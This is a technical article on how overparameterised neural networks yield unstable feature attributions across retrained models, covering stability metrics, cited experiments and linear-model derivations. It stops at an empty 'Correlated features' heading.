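# Overparameterisation and the stability of explanations across retrained models

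## What are overparameterisation and explanation stability?

A machine learning model is overparameterised when it has more parameters, or adjustable numbers, than it needs to fit its training data exactly. Explanation stability is the extent to which explanations of a model's predictions stay the same after retraining. Both issues arise in neural networks because they are often very large and their training starts from random numbers, so two training runs rarely end with the same parameter values.

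In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 copies of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on Imagenette, a collection of photographs in ten classes such as church, parachute and golf ball. All the copies used the same training images, and their accuracy on held-out photographs ranged from 87.4% to 89.1%. The researchers then computed how strongly each pixel of a photograph influenced the networks' class scores. Although the networks were similarly accurate, the areas that stood out in two of them had almost no overlap for one picture of a golf ball. Woerl and colleagues picked those two by hand to show how large the differences can get, so a typical pair may agree better.

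### Parameters, seeds and the interpolation threshold

A parameter is a number that training adjusts. In a neural network, most parameters are weights on the connections between units. Training begins with random weights, runs through the examples in random order, and changes the weights a little after each batch to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors. The seed is the number that fixes those random choices. A retrain is a new training run of the same architecture on the same task. Retrains can differ in their initial weights, their data order or the data themselves.

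A model interpolates its training data when it fits every example exactly. A straight line has two parameters and can pass through any two points with different x-values, but usually not through three. A parabola has three parameters, and exactly one passes through any three such points. A cubic has four, and infinitely many pass through the same three points. The interpolation threshold is the model size at which an exact fit first becomes possible, and a model larger than this is overparameterised.

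Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, give a rule for how many parameters a neural network needs to fit its training data. A network with one output is expected to need at least as many parameters as there are training examples. For a network with several outputs, such as a classifier that scores ten classes, this minimum is multiplied by the number of outputs. If p is the number of parameters, n the number of training examples and K the number of outputs, the training data fix nK values, and the parameter-to-output ratio p/(nK) roughly indicates the model's spare capacity.

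In one experiment, Belkin and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer on 4,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, in ten classes, so nK is 40,000. A network with H hidden units has 785H + 10(H + 1) = 795H + 10 parameters. The ratio of parameters to nK is therefore 0.99 with 50 hidden units (39,760 parameters), 1.01 with 51 (40,555 parameters) and almost ten with 500. They observed the threshold at nK in this experiment.

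The same architecture can be overparameterised on one dataset but not on another. ImageNet has about a million examples and a thousand classes, hence around a billion output values, and Belkin and colleagues point out that many networks for ImageNet have fewer parameters than this. ResNet-18 has roughly 11 million, so its ratio of parameters to output values is near 0.01. Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet, has only ten classes and roughly ten thousand training images, hence around 100,000 output values, so the ratio for ResNet-18 is near 100.

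"Parameter-to-output ratio" is not an established term, and a reader who sees it without the formula could reasonably take it to mean parameters per output unit, p/K, which depends only on the architecture. When the training set for the 51-unit digit network grows from 4,000 to 40,000 digits, p/K stays at about 4,056, while p/(nK) falls from 1.01 to 0.10.

The threshold also doesn't have to fall at a ratio of one. Counting nK values treats every output as an equation that the parameters must satisfy, which suits squared loss, where each output has an exact numerical target. Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy loss, which penalises a low probability on the correct class. To classify every training example correctly, these networks only have to score the right class above the others, and an inequality constrains the parameters less than an equation does. (The loss itself never reaches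 zero, but keeps shrinking as the scores grow.) Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* that what a network fits in practice also depends on its labels, architecture and optimiser. The ratio is therefore better for distinguishing a network with a ratio of 0.01 from one with a ratio of 100 than for distinguishing 0.9 from 1.1.

### Are large language models overparameterised?

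By a simple count, today's large language models are far below a ratio of one. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or a piece of a word, so each token of training text is a data point to fit. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Developers have since trained models on far more tokens per parameter. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, compared 257 base models whose reports state both parameter and token counts. Among dense models (those that use all their parameters on every token) with 1 to 10 billion parameters, the median was 1,040 training tokens per parameter. Some of those tokens may be repeats, but even four passes over the same text would leave 260 distinct tokens per parameter. Counting one output value per token, 1,040 tokens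 per parameter gives a ratio of about 0.001. The ratio is far smaller if K counts a score for every entry in the model's vocabulary.

Larger models tend to have less training data per parameter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists 96 tokens per parameter for Qwen2-72B and 26 for Nemotron-4 340B, both from 2024. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so the ratio can be calculated using either all parameters or only the active ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports 33 trillion training tokens for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. That is about 21 tokens per parameter, or about 670 per active parameter.

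Tokens are a crude unit, though, because much of any text is predictable from the rest of it, so a trillion tokens do not amount to a trillion independent constraints on a model. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured in bits instead. They trained small GPT-style models on random strings, which can only be memorised, and estimated a storage capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. The change in test error associated with the interpolation threshold began when the information in the dataset exceeded that capacity. At the same rate, an 8-billion-parameter model could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues cite a model of that size whose 15 trillion training tokens take up around 7 terabytes, and compression is very unlikely to shrink that text by the factor of about two thousand needed to make it fit. The capacity estimate comes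 from models with at most a few million parameters, but it would have to be badly wrong at the larger scale for the model to be able to store all its training text.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reaches the same view on weaker grounds, since it interprets a belief in the field and does not measure any particular model. It takes the belief that language models need only scaling to assume that current models still fall short of the complexity of language, with more skills to learn than dimensions to keep those skills apart.

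The count seems convincing for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, so results about overparameterised networks need a further argument before anyone applies them to pre-trained language models. In fine-tuning, by contrast, a company that adjusts all 8 billion parameters of a model on 10,000 documents with two possible labels has a ratio of 400,000. However, the run starts from pre-trained weights rather than random ones, which may limit how much its results can vary.

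### How attribution methods work

An attribution is a list of scores that indicate how much each input feature contributed to one output. For images, the features are usually pixels, and people display the scores as a heat map, or saliency map.

The simplest method, the input gradient, is the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel, so a large value means a small change in that pixel would change the score a lot. *SmoothGrad* (2017), which introduced averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image, describes raw gradient maps as visually noisy and only roughly related to the regions a person would pick out.

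A plain gradient can be close to zero for a feature that has already had its full effect on the model's output. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a reference input z, such as a black image, to the actual input x. The score of feature i is (xᵢ − zᵢ) times that average. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at x and at z. If the output at z is zero, they add up to the output at x, which is how *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes the sum.

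Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout among players; here the features are the players. To calculate them, one takes an input from a background dataset, replaces its features one at a time with those of the input of interest, and records how much each replacement changes the model's output. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders and all the background inputs. SHAP is the software library that popularised the method, and people also use the name for the scores. The computation needed for exact values grows exponentially with the number of features, so most versions approximate them, often by sampling.

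LIME fits a linear model that approximates the network near one input, typically using the network's outputs on randomly altered copies of that input. The coefficients of the linear model are the attribution.

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, the usual design for images. It works at a hidden layer, where the network has already turned pixels into maps of more complex features. It weights each map by the gradient of the class score with respect to that map, then adds the weighted maps together. The result is coarser than a pixel map because the network has reduced the resolution of the image by that layer.

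### What can change between two explanations

Random choices in training, both of initial weights and of data order, can make two attributions for the same prediction disagree. Woerl and colleagues trained one group of ResNet-18s from identical initial weights, so that only the batches varied randomly. The strength of the average attribution map relative to the spread across runs rose from 0.69 to 0.83, but the important features still appeared in different places across the maps.

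Training on a new sample of data differs from retraining on the same data because it changes the evidence. Even a linear regression with a single best solution gives slightly different coefficients on a new sample, which statisticians treat as ordinary sampling error. Woerl and colleagues kept the dataset fixed, so none of the variation in their maps comes from changes in the data.

The explainer can also add variation when the model doesn't change. LIME and sampled versions of SHAP use random samples, so their explanations can differ between runs. Meaningful Perturbation searches for an image mask that suppresses the class score, and *SAM* (2020) reports that changing the random seed for the initial mask changed the resulting maps, though less for robust classifiers. Drawing more samples reduces the noise in LIME and SHAP. Researchers comparing retrained models have to control this noise,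 or they will attribute it to retraining. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) control it for this reason in *Partial Order in Chaos*. Input gradients, by contrast, are always the same for a fixed network and image.

Retrains are only a sample of the models that fit the data well. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given class whose loss is within a stated tolerance of a reference model's. Laberge and colleagues define it with a fixed ceiling ε on the training loss, as R(H, ε) = {h in H : loss(h) ≤ ε}, where H is the class of models. The set can include good models that the usual training procedure never reaches. Laberge and colleagues warn that an ensemble of retrains may therefore understate how many different explanations are compatible with the data.

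### Explaining the model and explaining the data

How much instability matters depends on what the explanation is for. An auditor who checks a lending model for unfair treatment wants to know which features that model uses. If a retrained copy uses different features, the explanation of the first model can still be correct. Retraining is a problem for the audit mainly when the lender replaces its model regularly, because an applicant might then get the same decision in spring and autumn but for different reasons.

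Instability is a much more direct problem for other users, who want to know what in the data predicts the outcome. Woerl and colleagues consider a researcher who trains a classifier on tissue images to find out which visible features are associated with a tumour's growth or its response to a drug. The researcher uses the network only to learn about the disease, but a feature that appears in the map from one run and not the next may depend more on the random seed than on the disease.

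Laberge and colleagues built a small problem with a known answer. The target is −8 cos(x₁ − x₂) cos(x₁ + x₂) + 1.5x₃ plus a little noise, so x₁ and x₂ have exactly symmetrical roles and a fourth input, x₄, has no effect. They sampled 1,000 points and trained five networks of about 1,500 parameters each, so the ratio of parameters to training points was about 1.5 or somewhat more. All five predicted well, with typical errors between 0.47 and 0.62 on a target whose standard deviation was 4.91. At a point where all four inputs had the same value, SHAP ranked x₂ above x₁ in four of the networks and x₁ above x₂ in the other, which had the second-lowest error of the five. Each ranking may faithfully describe its own network, but both are wrong as claims about the process that generated the data. Someone who had trained only one network would have had no sign of the error.

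## How is disagreement between the explanations of retrained models measured?

Two attributions can be nearly identical in size and still put a different feature first, so how unstable explanations look depends on how researchers compare them. Suppose two retrains give these attributions for the same prediction over four features:

a = (0.40, 0.35, 0.15, 0.10)

b = (0.35, 0.40, 0.10, 0.15)

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
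|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² | 0.10 |
| Cosine similarity | Σaᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖‖b‖) | 0.98 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)) | 0.6 |
| Top-2 overlap | features in both top twos / 2 | 1 |
| Top-1 overlap | 1 if the leading feature is the same, otherwise 0 | 0 |

Here ‖a‖ is the Euclidean length of list a, √Σaᵢ², n is the number of features, and dᵢ is the difference between feature i's ranks in the two lists. If these were loan decisions, an applicant told only the main reason for a refusal would get a different reason from each model, but an engineer who computed the cosine would conclude that the models agree.

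### What each comparison leaves out

Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of the two lists of scores, so doubling every score in one list doesn't change it. The largest scores dominate the result. Two long lists of unrelated random numbers centred on zero have a cosine near 0, but saliency maps often show absolute values, which make every score positive and raise the cosine. If the random numbers follow a normal distribution, taking absolute values raises it to 2/π, or about 0.64, so two saliency maps with a cosine of 0.64 may be unrelated.

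Rank correlation ignores the size of scores, so two negligible features that swap places count as much as the top two. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 ranks, and most of them may belong to pixels that hardly matter. Rank correlation also depends on whether the scores keep their signs. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. Integrated Gradients maps still looked much like the originals, but the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *How Good is your Explanation?* (Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2020) suggests that such resemblance probably arises because Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradient by the input, which is the same for every network.

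Top-k overlap is the number of features that appear in both top-k lists, divided by k. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, note that practitioners regard it as a key measure of disagreement. They cite *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), which compared explanation methods, not retrained models. The overlap ignores the order of features within the top k, and it ignores their signs unless one counts only features whose signs match. It can change abruptly with k. In the example, it is 0 for k = 1, 1 for k = 2 and 0.67 for k = 3. A common variant, Jaccard similarity, divides instead by the number of distinct features in the two lists combined, which gives 0.5 for k = 3.

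For images, researchers also use the structural similarity index, SSIM, which compares two maps one small window at a time. If the windows have means mₐ and m_b, variances vₐ and v_b, and covariance c, then

SSIM = (2mₐm_b + C₁)(2c + C₂) / ((mₐ² + m_b² + C₁)(vₐ + v_b + C₂)),

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole map is the average over windows. Where both maps are almost blank, the constants dominate and the score is close to 1, so a large empty background can make two maps look similar. The result also depends on how one rescales the maps beforehand.

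None of these measures can show that two networks use the same evidence. As Fel and colleagues observe, two maps can highlight the same pixels even when the networks respond to different visual features there, such as colour in one and shape in the other.

### Signal and noise across many retrains

With more than two retrains, one can compare the average attribution with the spread around it. Let μᵢ be the mean score of feature i across retrains and σᵢ its standard deviation. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is

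s = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖.

This ratio has an approximate link to the cosine between two runs. Write the attributions from two runs as μ + e₁ and μ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are deviations that average to zero. If the runs are independent, the terms containing deviations cancel on average when one multiplies the two lists, so the expected product is ‖μ‖². The expected squared length of each list is ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖². When there are many features and their deviations are mostly unrelated, the actual product and lengths stay close to these expected values, and

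cosine ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖²) = s² / (1 + s²).

An SNR of 0.59 therefore means a typical cosine of about 0.26, an SNR of 1 gives 0.5, and an SNR of 3 gives 0.9. Woerl and colleagues found that the SNR rose from 0.69 to 0.83 when their networks shared initial weights, which on this definition corresponds to a rise in cosine from about 0.32 to 0.41.

The SNR and the predicted cosine can be misleading when their assumptions don't hold. Retrains that share initial weights are independent only given those weights, so their SNR can overstate the agreement among runs with different initial weights. The cosine for an individual pair can be far from the predicted value when there are few features, as in a table with ten columns, or when features vary together, as neighbouring pixels tend to. The average of a limited number of runs also contains some noise that is counted as signal, so thirty runs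 of pure noise would give an SNR of about 0.18 instead of zero.

The SNR also has a limitation, because it treats each feature separately and ignores which features vary together. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert show this in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* with pairs of explanations of a short text. For a numerical version, suppose two runs score four words (5, 4, 3, 2) and (3, 2, 1, 0). Exchanging the two runs' scores for the second and fourth words gives (5, 2, 3, 0) and (3, 4, 1, 2). Each word still has the same two scores, so the SNR is the same, but the Pearson correlation between the runs falls from 1 to 0.12. Correlation in turn misses constant shifts. It is 1 for the original pair even though the runs' scores for every word differ by 2, and it would be 1 for any other constant difference.

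Bogaert and colleagues recommend comparing set-ups by the correlation between each run's explanation and the mean explanation, and using box plots to inspect the spread for individual words. Their version of the SNR is a ratio of variances, so its values are comparable to s², not s. It measures signal as the variance of the mean scores across words, so the signal is zero when every word has the same mean score. By contrast, the formula for s would give pure noise an SNR of about 1.3 after absolute values are taken, because every feature would then have the same positive mean.

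Any measure based on a mean can hide distinct groups of explanations. If half the runs rely on one word and half on another, both words get a middling mean score, a pattern found in none of the runs. Bogaert and colleagues raise this possibility for their own models but do not resolve it.

### Training a classifier to tell two models apart

Another approach is to collect attributions from two models over many inputs and train a classifier to predict which model each attribution came from. If half the examples come from each model, random guessing gives an accuracy A of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The accuracy can be converted to a consistency score, 2(1 − A), which is 1 at chance and 0 at perfect separation.

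Consistency can be zero even when the attributions are very similar. Suppose that two models' attributions differ only in one feature, which always gets a score of 0.02 from one model and 0.03 from the other. If the other scores are much larger, the cosine is almost 1 for every input. But a classifier with a cut-off of 0.025 on that feature is always right, so consistency is zero. The classifier's accuracy depends on how reliably it can detect a difference, not on the size of the difference.

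The score can also be 1 when the two models' explanations of each image disagree. If the models highlight unrelated features on each image, but both highlight every feature equally often over the whole dataset, the classifier may do no better than chance. A consistency percentage therefore needs its formula beside it. For example, the average of about 33% that *Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2022) reports for identical networks with different training set-ups is not comparable to a cosine of 0.33.

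### Separating retraining from the explainer's randomness

Müller and colleagues trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 text classifiers on news articles. To isolate the effect of retraining, they varied only the initial weights and kept the training examples in the same order. They kept only models whose accuracy was within 5% of the best, and compared two models only on inputs where both predicted the same class, since an attribution explains the score of one class.

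They also measured how much explanations varied when the model didn't change. For each input they ran SmoothGrad, KernelSHAP (a sampled version of SHAP) and LIME ten times and calculated the average Euclidean distance between the results. On a breast cancer dataset, the distance for KernelSHAP was about 83,000 with 25 samples (the default in the library they used), 0.45 with 50 and 0.21 with 125. SmoothGrad's distance fell from 0.025 to 0.011 between 25 and 125 samples, which fits the usual rule that halving sampling noise takes four times as many samples. Integrated Gradients involves no random sampling, but its result depends on the number of steps along the path from the reference input.

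Some models needed up to twelve times as many samples or steps as others before their explanations settled, so a setting that works for one retrained model may be too low for another. Müller and colleagues then compared the retrained models using 300 samples for KernelSHAP and LIME. The Euclidean and top-k measures mostly gave very different results, and which one indicated more disagreement depended on the dataset and the attribution method.

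Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, separated the variation caused by retraining from the variation caused by the explainer. They used four tabular datasets, from 392 medical records to about 46,000 census records, and five kinds of model, from decision trees to FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables. They changed the training seed in one set of runs. In the other, they kept the trained model and changed the explainer's seed, which selects SHAP's background examples. Five runs gave ten pairs of explanations for each input.

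On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than the explainer's seed did, but on the two large ones the explainer's seed mattered more. These two effects are not fully separated, because SHAP also samples combinations of features and the seeds didn't control all of that sampling. Neural networks often varied more than the other models, but Hwang and colleagues caution that this does not establish an effect of parameter count.

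To judge whether a distance was large, they compared it with random baselines. For Euclidean distance, they divided a fixed total attribution T at random among d features, with an average share ρ going to a leading group of r features. The typical distance between two such divisions is

√[ 2T²/(κ + 1) × (1 − ρ²/r − (1 − ρ)²/(d − r)) ],

where a larger κ keeps the random divisions closer to their average. For rankings, they started from one order of the features and shuffled it twice, making a shuffle less likely the more pairs of features it reversed. The average distance between the two shuffled rankings was the baseline. They tried several settings for each baseline and counted how many pairs of explanations exceeded the lowest value.

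The results depended heavily on the measure. For FT-Transformer on a credit-scoring dataset, with the model fixed and 100 background examples, about 0% of pairs exceeded the Euclidean baseline, but 49% exceeded the baseline for the top three features. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many features had small, similar scores, so slight changes could reorder them.

The contrast between 0% and 49% is partly due to one baseline being stricter than the other. With ten features, as in this dataset, the lowest Euclidean baseline the formula gives is about 0.125. The sampled explanations were, on average, only 0.006 to 0.010 away from explanations that used all the training data as background. But in the top-three comparison, replacing a single feature was enough to exceed the baseline. The leading feature differed in 43% of pairs, a simpler measure that needs no baseline and still shows serious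 instability.

With 1,600 background examples, the share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49% to 19%. Summarising the training data by clustering made the explanations much more repeatable, but on the same dataset 78% to 90% of these explanations had a different top three from the explanation that used all the data. An explanation can therefore be stable because the explainer distorts it in the same way each time.

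### Retraining on different parts of the data

Fel and colleagues asked whether the explanation of an image changes when that image is left out of the training data. They split each dataset into five folds and trained five networks, each on four of the folds. For each image, they compared the attribution from the network that had not trained on it with the attributions from the networks that had. They measured the distance between two attributions as one minus the absolute value of their Spearman correlation, so a completely reversed ranking counts as perfect agreement.

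They put a distance in the set S⁼ if both networks classified the image correctly and in S^≠ if only one did, and ignored cases where both were wrong. Their score for mean generalisability is

MeGe = 1 / (1 + average distance in S⁼),

so it is higher when correct networks have similar explanations. Relative consistency, ReCo, measures how well a distance threshold separates the two sets. For a threshold γ, let P(γ) be the share of distances up to γ that belong to S⁼, and Q(γ) the share of distances above γ that belong to S^≠. Then

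ReCo = max over γ of [P(γ) + Q(γ) − 1].

A ReCo of 1 means perfect separation. The score rests on the assumption that networks that disagree about the class should also have different explanations.

These measures don't isolate the effect of the random seed, because the networks were also trained on different data, with any two sharing only three of their four training folds. The stated distance lies between 0 and 1, so MeGe should never be below 0.5, yet some of the reported scores are between 0.36 and 0.46. The published values were apparently scaled differently, so they are safest to use for comparisons within the paper.

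MeGe and ReCo both fell when Fel and colleagues added noise to the weights or trained on wrong labels, as a measure of explanation quality should. A standard fidelity score, which tests whether an attribution reflects the network's own behaviour, hardly changed, since an explanation can faithfully describe a bad network. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Grad-CAM had a MeGe of 0.72 and a ReCo of 0.64, while plain gradients had 0.45 and 0.15. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage may come from its coarse maps, which have less fine detail that could differ between models. Integrated Gradients had a higher MeGe than plain gradients, at 0.58, but a lower ReCo, at 0.11. Fel and colleagues suspect that multiplying by the input inflated its MeGe.

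They also tested 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output cannot change by more than the input does. ReCo rose from 0.15 to 0.81 for plain gradients and from 0.11 to 0.60 for Integrated Gradients. It barely changed for Grad-CAM and fell from 0.49 to 0.24 for its variant Grad-CAM++. Accuracy was similar. However, the constrained networks had only three convolutional layers, compared with about 17 in ResNet-18, so the improvement could come partly from the simpler architecture.

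## Why can models that fit the same data equally well explain it differently?

A model with more parameters than it needs usually has many exact fits to its training data, and these fits can give the inputs different weights. In the smallest case, a model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on one example, with inputs x = (1, 1) and target y = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example exactly.

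In a linear model, the input gradient is the list of weights. Integrated Gradients with a reference input of zero multiplies each weight by its feature's value, which is 1 here, so both methods give the attribution (a, 2 − a). If a is 1, the features get equal credit. If a is 2, the first feature gets all of it. If a is 3, the second feature gets a score of −1, meaning it counts against the prediction.

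The initial weights determine which of these solutions gradient descent on the squared error reaches. Because both inputs equal 1, every step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. A run that starts from (0.5, −0.1) ends at (1.3, 0.7), and a run that starts from (−0.4, 0.2) ends at (0.7, 1.3). Both models predict 2, but their weights rank the features in opposite orders.

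### The part of the initial weights that survives training

Suppose a linear regression has p weights and n training examples, with p larger than n. If no example's feature vector is a weighted sum of the others, the weights can move in p − n independent directions without changing any training prediction.

The gradient of the squared error is proportional to Xᵀ(Xw − y), a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its current error. Every step therefore moves the weights along some combination of training inputs. The weights keep their initial values in any direction at right angles to all of those inputs, however long training lasts. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call these directions a frozen subspace.

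With small enough steps, training from initial weights w₀ ends at

w = X⁺y + (I − X⁺X)w₀,

a result that Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) use in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*. Here I is the identity matrix and X⁺ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse of X. The term X⁺y is the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean length, and it is the same for every seed. The term (I − X⁺X)w₀ is the part of the initial weights at right angles to every training input. In the two-weight example, X⁺y is (1, 1), and the initial weights (0.5, −0.1) add (0.3, −0.3), which gives (1.3, 0.7) again.

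The order of the data doesn't affect this end point. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) proves that updating on one example at a time also leads to the exact fit closest to the initial weights, if the steps are small enough. Neural networks are less simple, and Woerl and colleagues' networks had different saliency maps even when they shared their initial weights.

Suppose now that the seed draws each initial weight independently, with mean zero and variance s². The total variance of the initial weights is s²p. Training removes all the variance in n directions and none in the other p − n, so the total variance of the final weights across seeds is s²(p − n). The surviving share is 1 − n/p. For 100 examples:

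| Weights p | Ratio p/n | Share of initial variance that survives | Total variance if s² = 1 | Total variance if s² = 1/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1.1 | 9% | 10 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 90% | 900 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 99% | 9,900 | 0.99 |

Since the weights are the input gradient, these totals are also the attribution variance summed over all features. An example that is a linear combination of others adds no new constraint on the weights, so n should count only linearly independent examples. If there are p of these, the solution is unique and the initial weights have no effect on the model once training has converged.

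The surviving part can also affect predictions. Neal and colleagues show that the variance of a prediction across initial weights is s² times the squared length of the part of the new input at right angles to the training inputs. Label noise adds a separate term when the data sample changes. In the two-weight example, one model predicts 2.6 for the input (2, 0) and the other predicts 1.4. Both models make the same prediction for any input whose two features are equal, so testing them only on such inputs could not reveal that they differ.

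### Starting from smaller weights, or from zero

If every weight starts at zero, the initial weights contribute nothing to the final ones, and every run ends at X⁺y, the shortest exact fit. *Fit without fear* (2021) explains why. The starting weights are a combination of the training inputs with all coefficients zero, and every update adds another such combination. The final weights must therefore also have that form, and X⁺y is the only exact fit that does.

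A less drastic option is to make s² smaller as the model grows. With s² = 1/p, the total variance is 1 − n/p, so it never exceeds 1. But attributions can still become less similar as p grows, because the signal may shrink too. Suppose the targets follow an exact linear rule whose weights have length 1, and the features are independent normal variables with equal variance. The training inputs then span n random directions out of p, so the mean attribution captures, on average, a share n/p of the rule's squared length. Since the total variance is 1 − n/p, the approximation cosine ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖²) gives a typical cosine between two retrains of about n/p. For n = 100, that is 0.91 with 110 weights, 0.10 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 10,000.

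Making the initial weights ten times smaller would cut their variance by a factor of 100. With 1,000 weights, this raises the cosine from 0.10 to about 0.92. Smaller initial weights also improve predictions. In a similar linear model, Advani and Saxe derive an error proportional to (1 − n/p)(σ² + s²) after long training without label noise, where σ² is the variance of the true weights and s² that of the initial weights. Initial weights as large as the true ones therefore double the error compared with starting from zero.

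A repeatable attribution can still misrepresent the process that generated the data. With p = 1,000 weights and n = 100 examples, training that starts with all weights at zero gives the same attribution on every run, but its typical cosine similarity with the true weights is only √(n/p), or about 0.32. In the two-weight example, training from zero always gives (1, 1), even if the true weights are (2, 0) and the second feature has no effect on the target.

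Most neural networks cannot be trained from all-zero weights, because the weights would receive no updates. But a network's output can start at zero, for example if the output of an identical copy is subtracted from it and both copies are then trained. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) prove in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* that a random non-zero initial output increases the error on new data, and propose an antisymmetrical initialisation of this kind to remove the increase. Their analysis is for networks that behave almost like linear models during training.

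Even when a network's initial output is zero, the seed can still affect the trained model because the hidden weights are random. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, analysed a network with one hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only the output weights and, when an exact fit is possible, finds the one with the smallest norm, as gradient descent from zero would. The analysis covers the limit in which the numbers of examples, input features and hidden units grow in fixed proportion. Two such networks with different hidden weights had the same error on ordinary test data, but their predictions differed almost as much as is possible for two networks with that error. A small shift of the inputs, designed to harm one network, roughly tripled its error but hardly affected a network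 with other hidden weights.

### Why extra outputs may not help

Adding outputs lowers the parameter-to-output ratio if the number of parameters stays fixed. In a linear model with separate weights for each output, however, adding an output also adds weights. With n training examples, K outputs and p weights per output, there are pK parameters and nK values to fit, so the ratio is pK/(nK) = p/n for any K.

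A model with 1,000 features, 100 examples and one output has a ratio of weights to values to fit of 10. With ten outputs, it has 10,000 weights and 1,000 values to fit, so the ratio is still 10. Each output is a separate regression on the same inputs. The targets for one output don't constrain the weights for another, so 90% of the initial variance remains in each regression.

Neural networks differ because their outputs usually share hidden layers. In Belkin and colleagues' digit classifier, each hidden unit adds 795 parameters, and all ten outputs depend on the 785 that are on its input side. Extra outputs can constrain those shared parameters, but how much depends on the tasks, so it can't be determined by counting output values.

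### Different functions and different parameter settings

Phuong's (2021) thesis, *Underspecification in deep learning*, separates two kinds of redundancy that extra parameters create. Many functions can fit the same training data, and many parameter settings can produce the same function. Input gradients, exact Shapley values and Integrated Gradients scores depend only on how the output responds to the input, so they change only if the function changes.

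Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their connections, can change the network's parameters but not the function it computes. A layer with 500 units has 500! possible orderings. Networks with ReLU units, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise, also allow rescaling. For example, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every prediction unchanged.

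Grad-CAM uses the network's hidden maps, but these changes don't affect it either. Reordering the maps leaves their weighted sum the same. Doubling a map halves the gradient of the class score with respect to it, so their product is unchanged.

Two retrained networks can therefore have very different parameter values and identical explanations. But *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) suggests that most of a large network's spare parameters do affect the function it computes. An architecture's functional dimension is the largest number of independent directions in which small parameter changes alter the function. For fully connected ReLU networks with at least two inputs and at least two units in every hidden layer, it equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units.

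A ReLU network the size of Belkin and colleagues' 500-unit digit classifier has 397,510 parameters, so its functional dimension is 397,010. The 40,000 output values in the training set can fix at most 40,000 of those dimensions. That leaves at least 357,010 independent directions in which a tiny change of parameters alters the function somewhere but, to a first approximation, doesn't change the training outputs.

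This count is a maximum for the architecture, and individual networks can fall below it. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) shows that the amount of redundancy varies between parameter settings of the same architecture. Grillo and Montúfar also construct networks in which every hidden unit is necessary, but a continuous range of other settings gives the same function, beyond those produced by reordering and rescaling. The count also does not measure how far training moves along any of these directions, or how much an attribution changes as a result.

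### Adding inputs and adding hidden units

Researchers can raise the parameter-to-output ratio by adding input features or by adding hidden units, but these are different experiments. In linear regression, each new feature adds one weight, one attribution score and one more direction in weight space that the data may not determine. Comparing these models across sizes therefore also means comparing attributions of different lengths.

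Adding hidden units increases the number of parameters but not the number of attribution scores, and sometimes it doesn't enlarge the set of functions the model can compute. Suppose the two-input model gets a layer of H linear hidden units, with no ReLU. It now has 2H weights into the layer and H out of it, so with one training example the ratio of parameters to examples is 3H. The network still computes a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, and fitting the example still requires only that a₁ and a₂ add up to 2. With 1,000 hidden units the ratio is 3,000, but the attribution can still vary in only one direction. Nonlinear units do enlarge the set of functions, so this result doesn't carry over to ordinary networks, but it shows that the ratio alone cannot determine how much explanations vary.

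*Memorizing without overfitting* (Rocks and Mehta, 2022) found a related difference in prediction error between linear regression and a network with a hidden layer. In linear regression, each added parameter comes with another input feature, so the same examples cover a smaller share of the input space. Adding parameters beyond the interpolation threshold therefore increased the bias, which is the error that remains after averaging over training sets. In the network, the number of hidden units can change while the number of inputs stays fixed, and adding hidden units reduced the bias.

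### Correlated features

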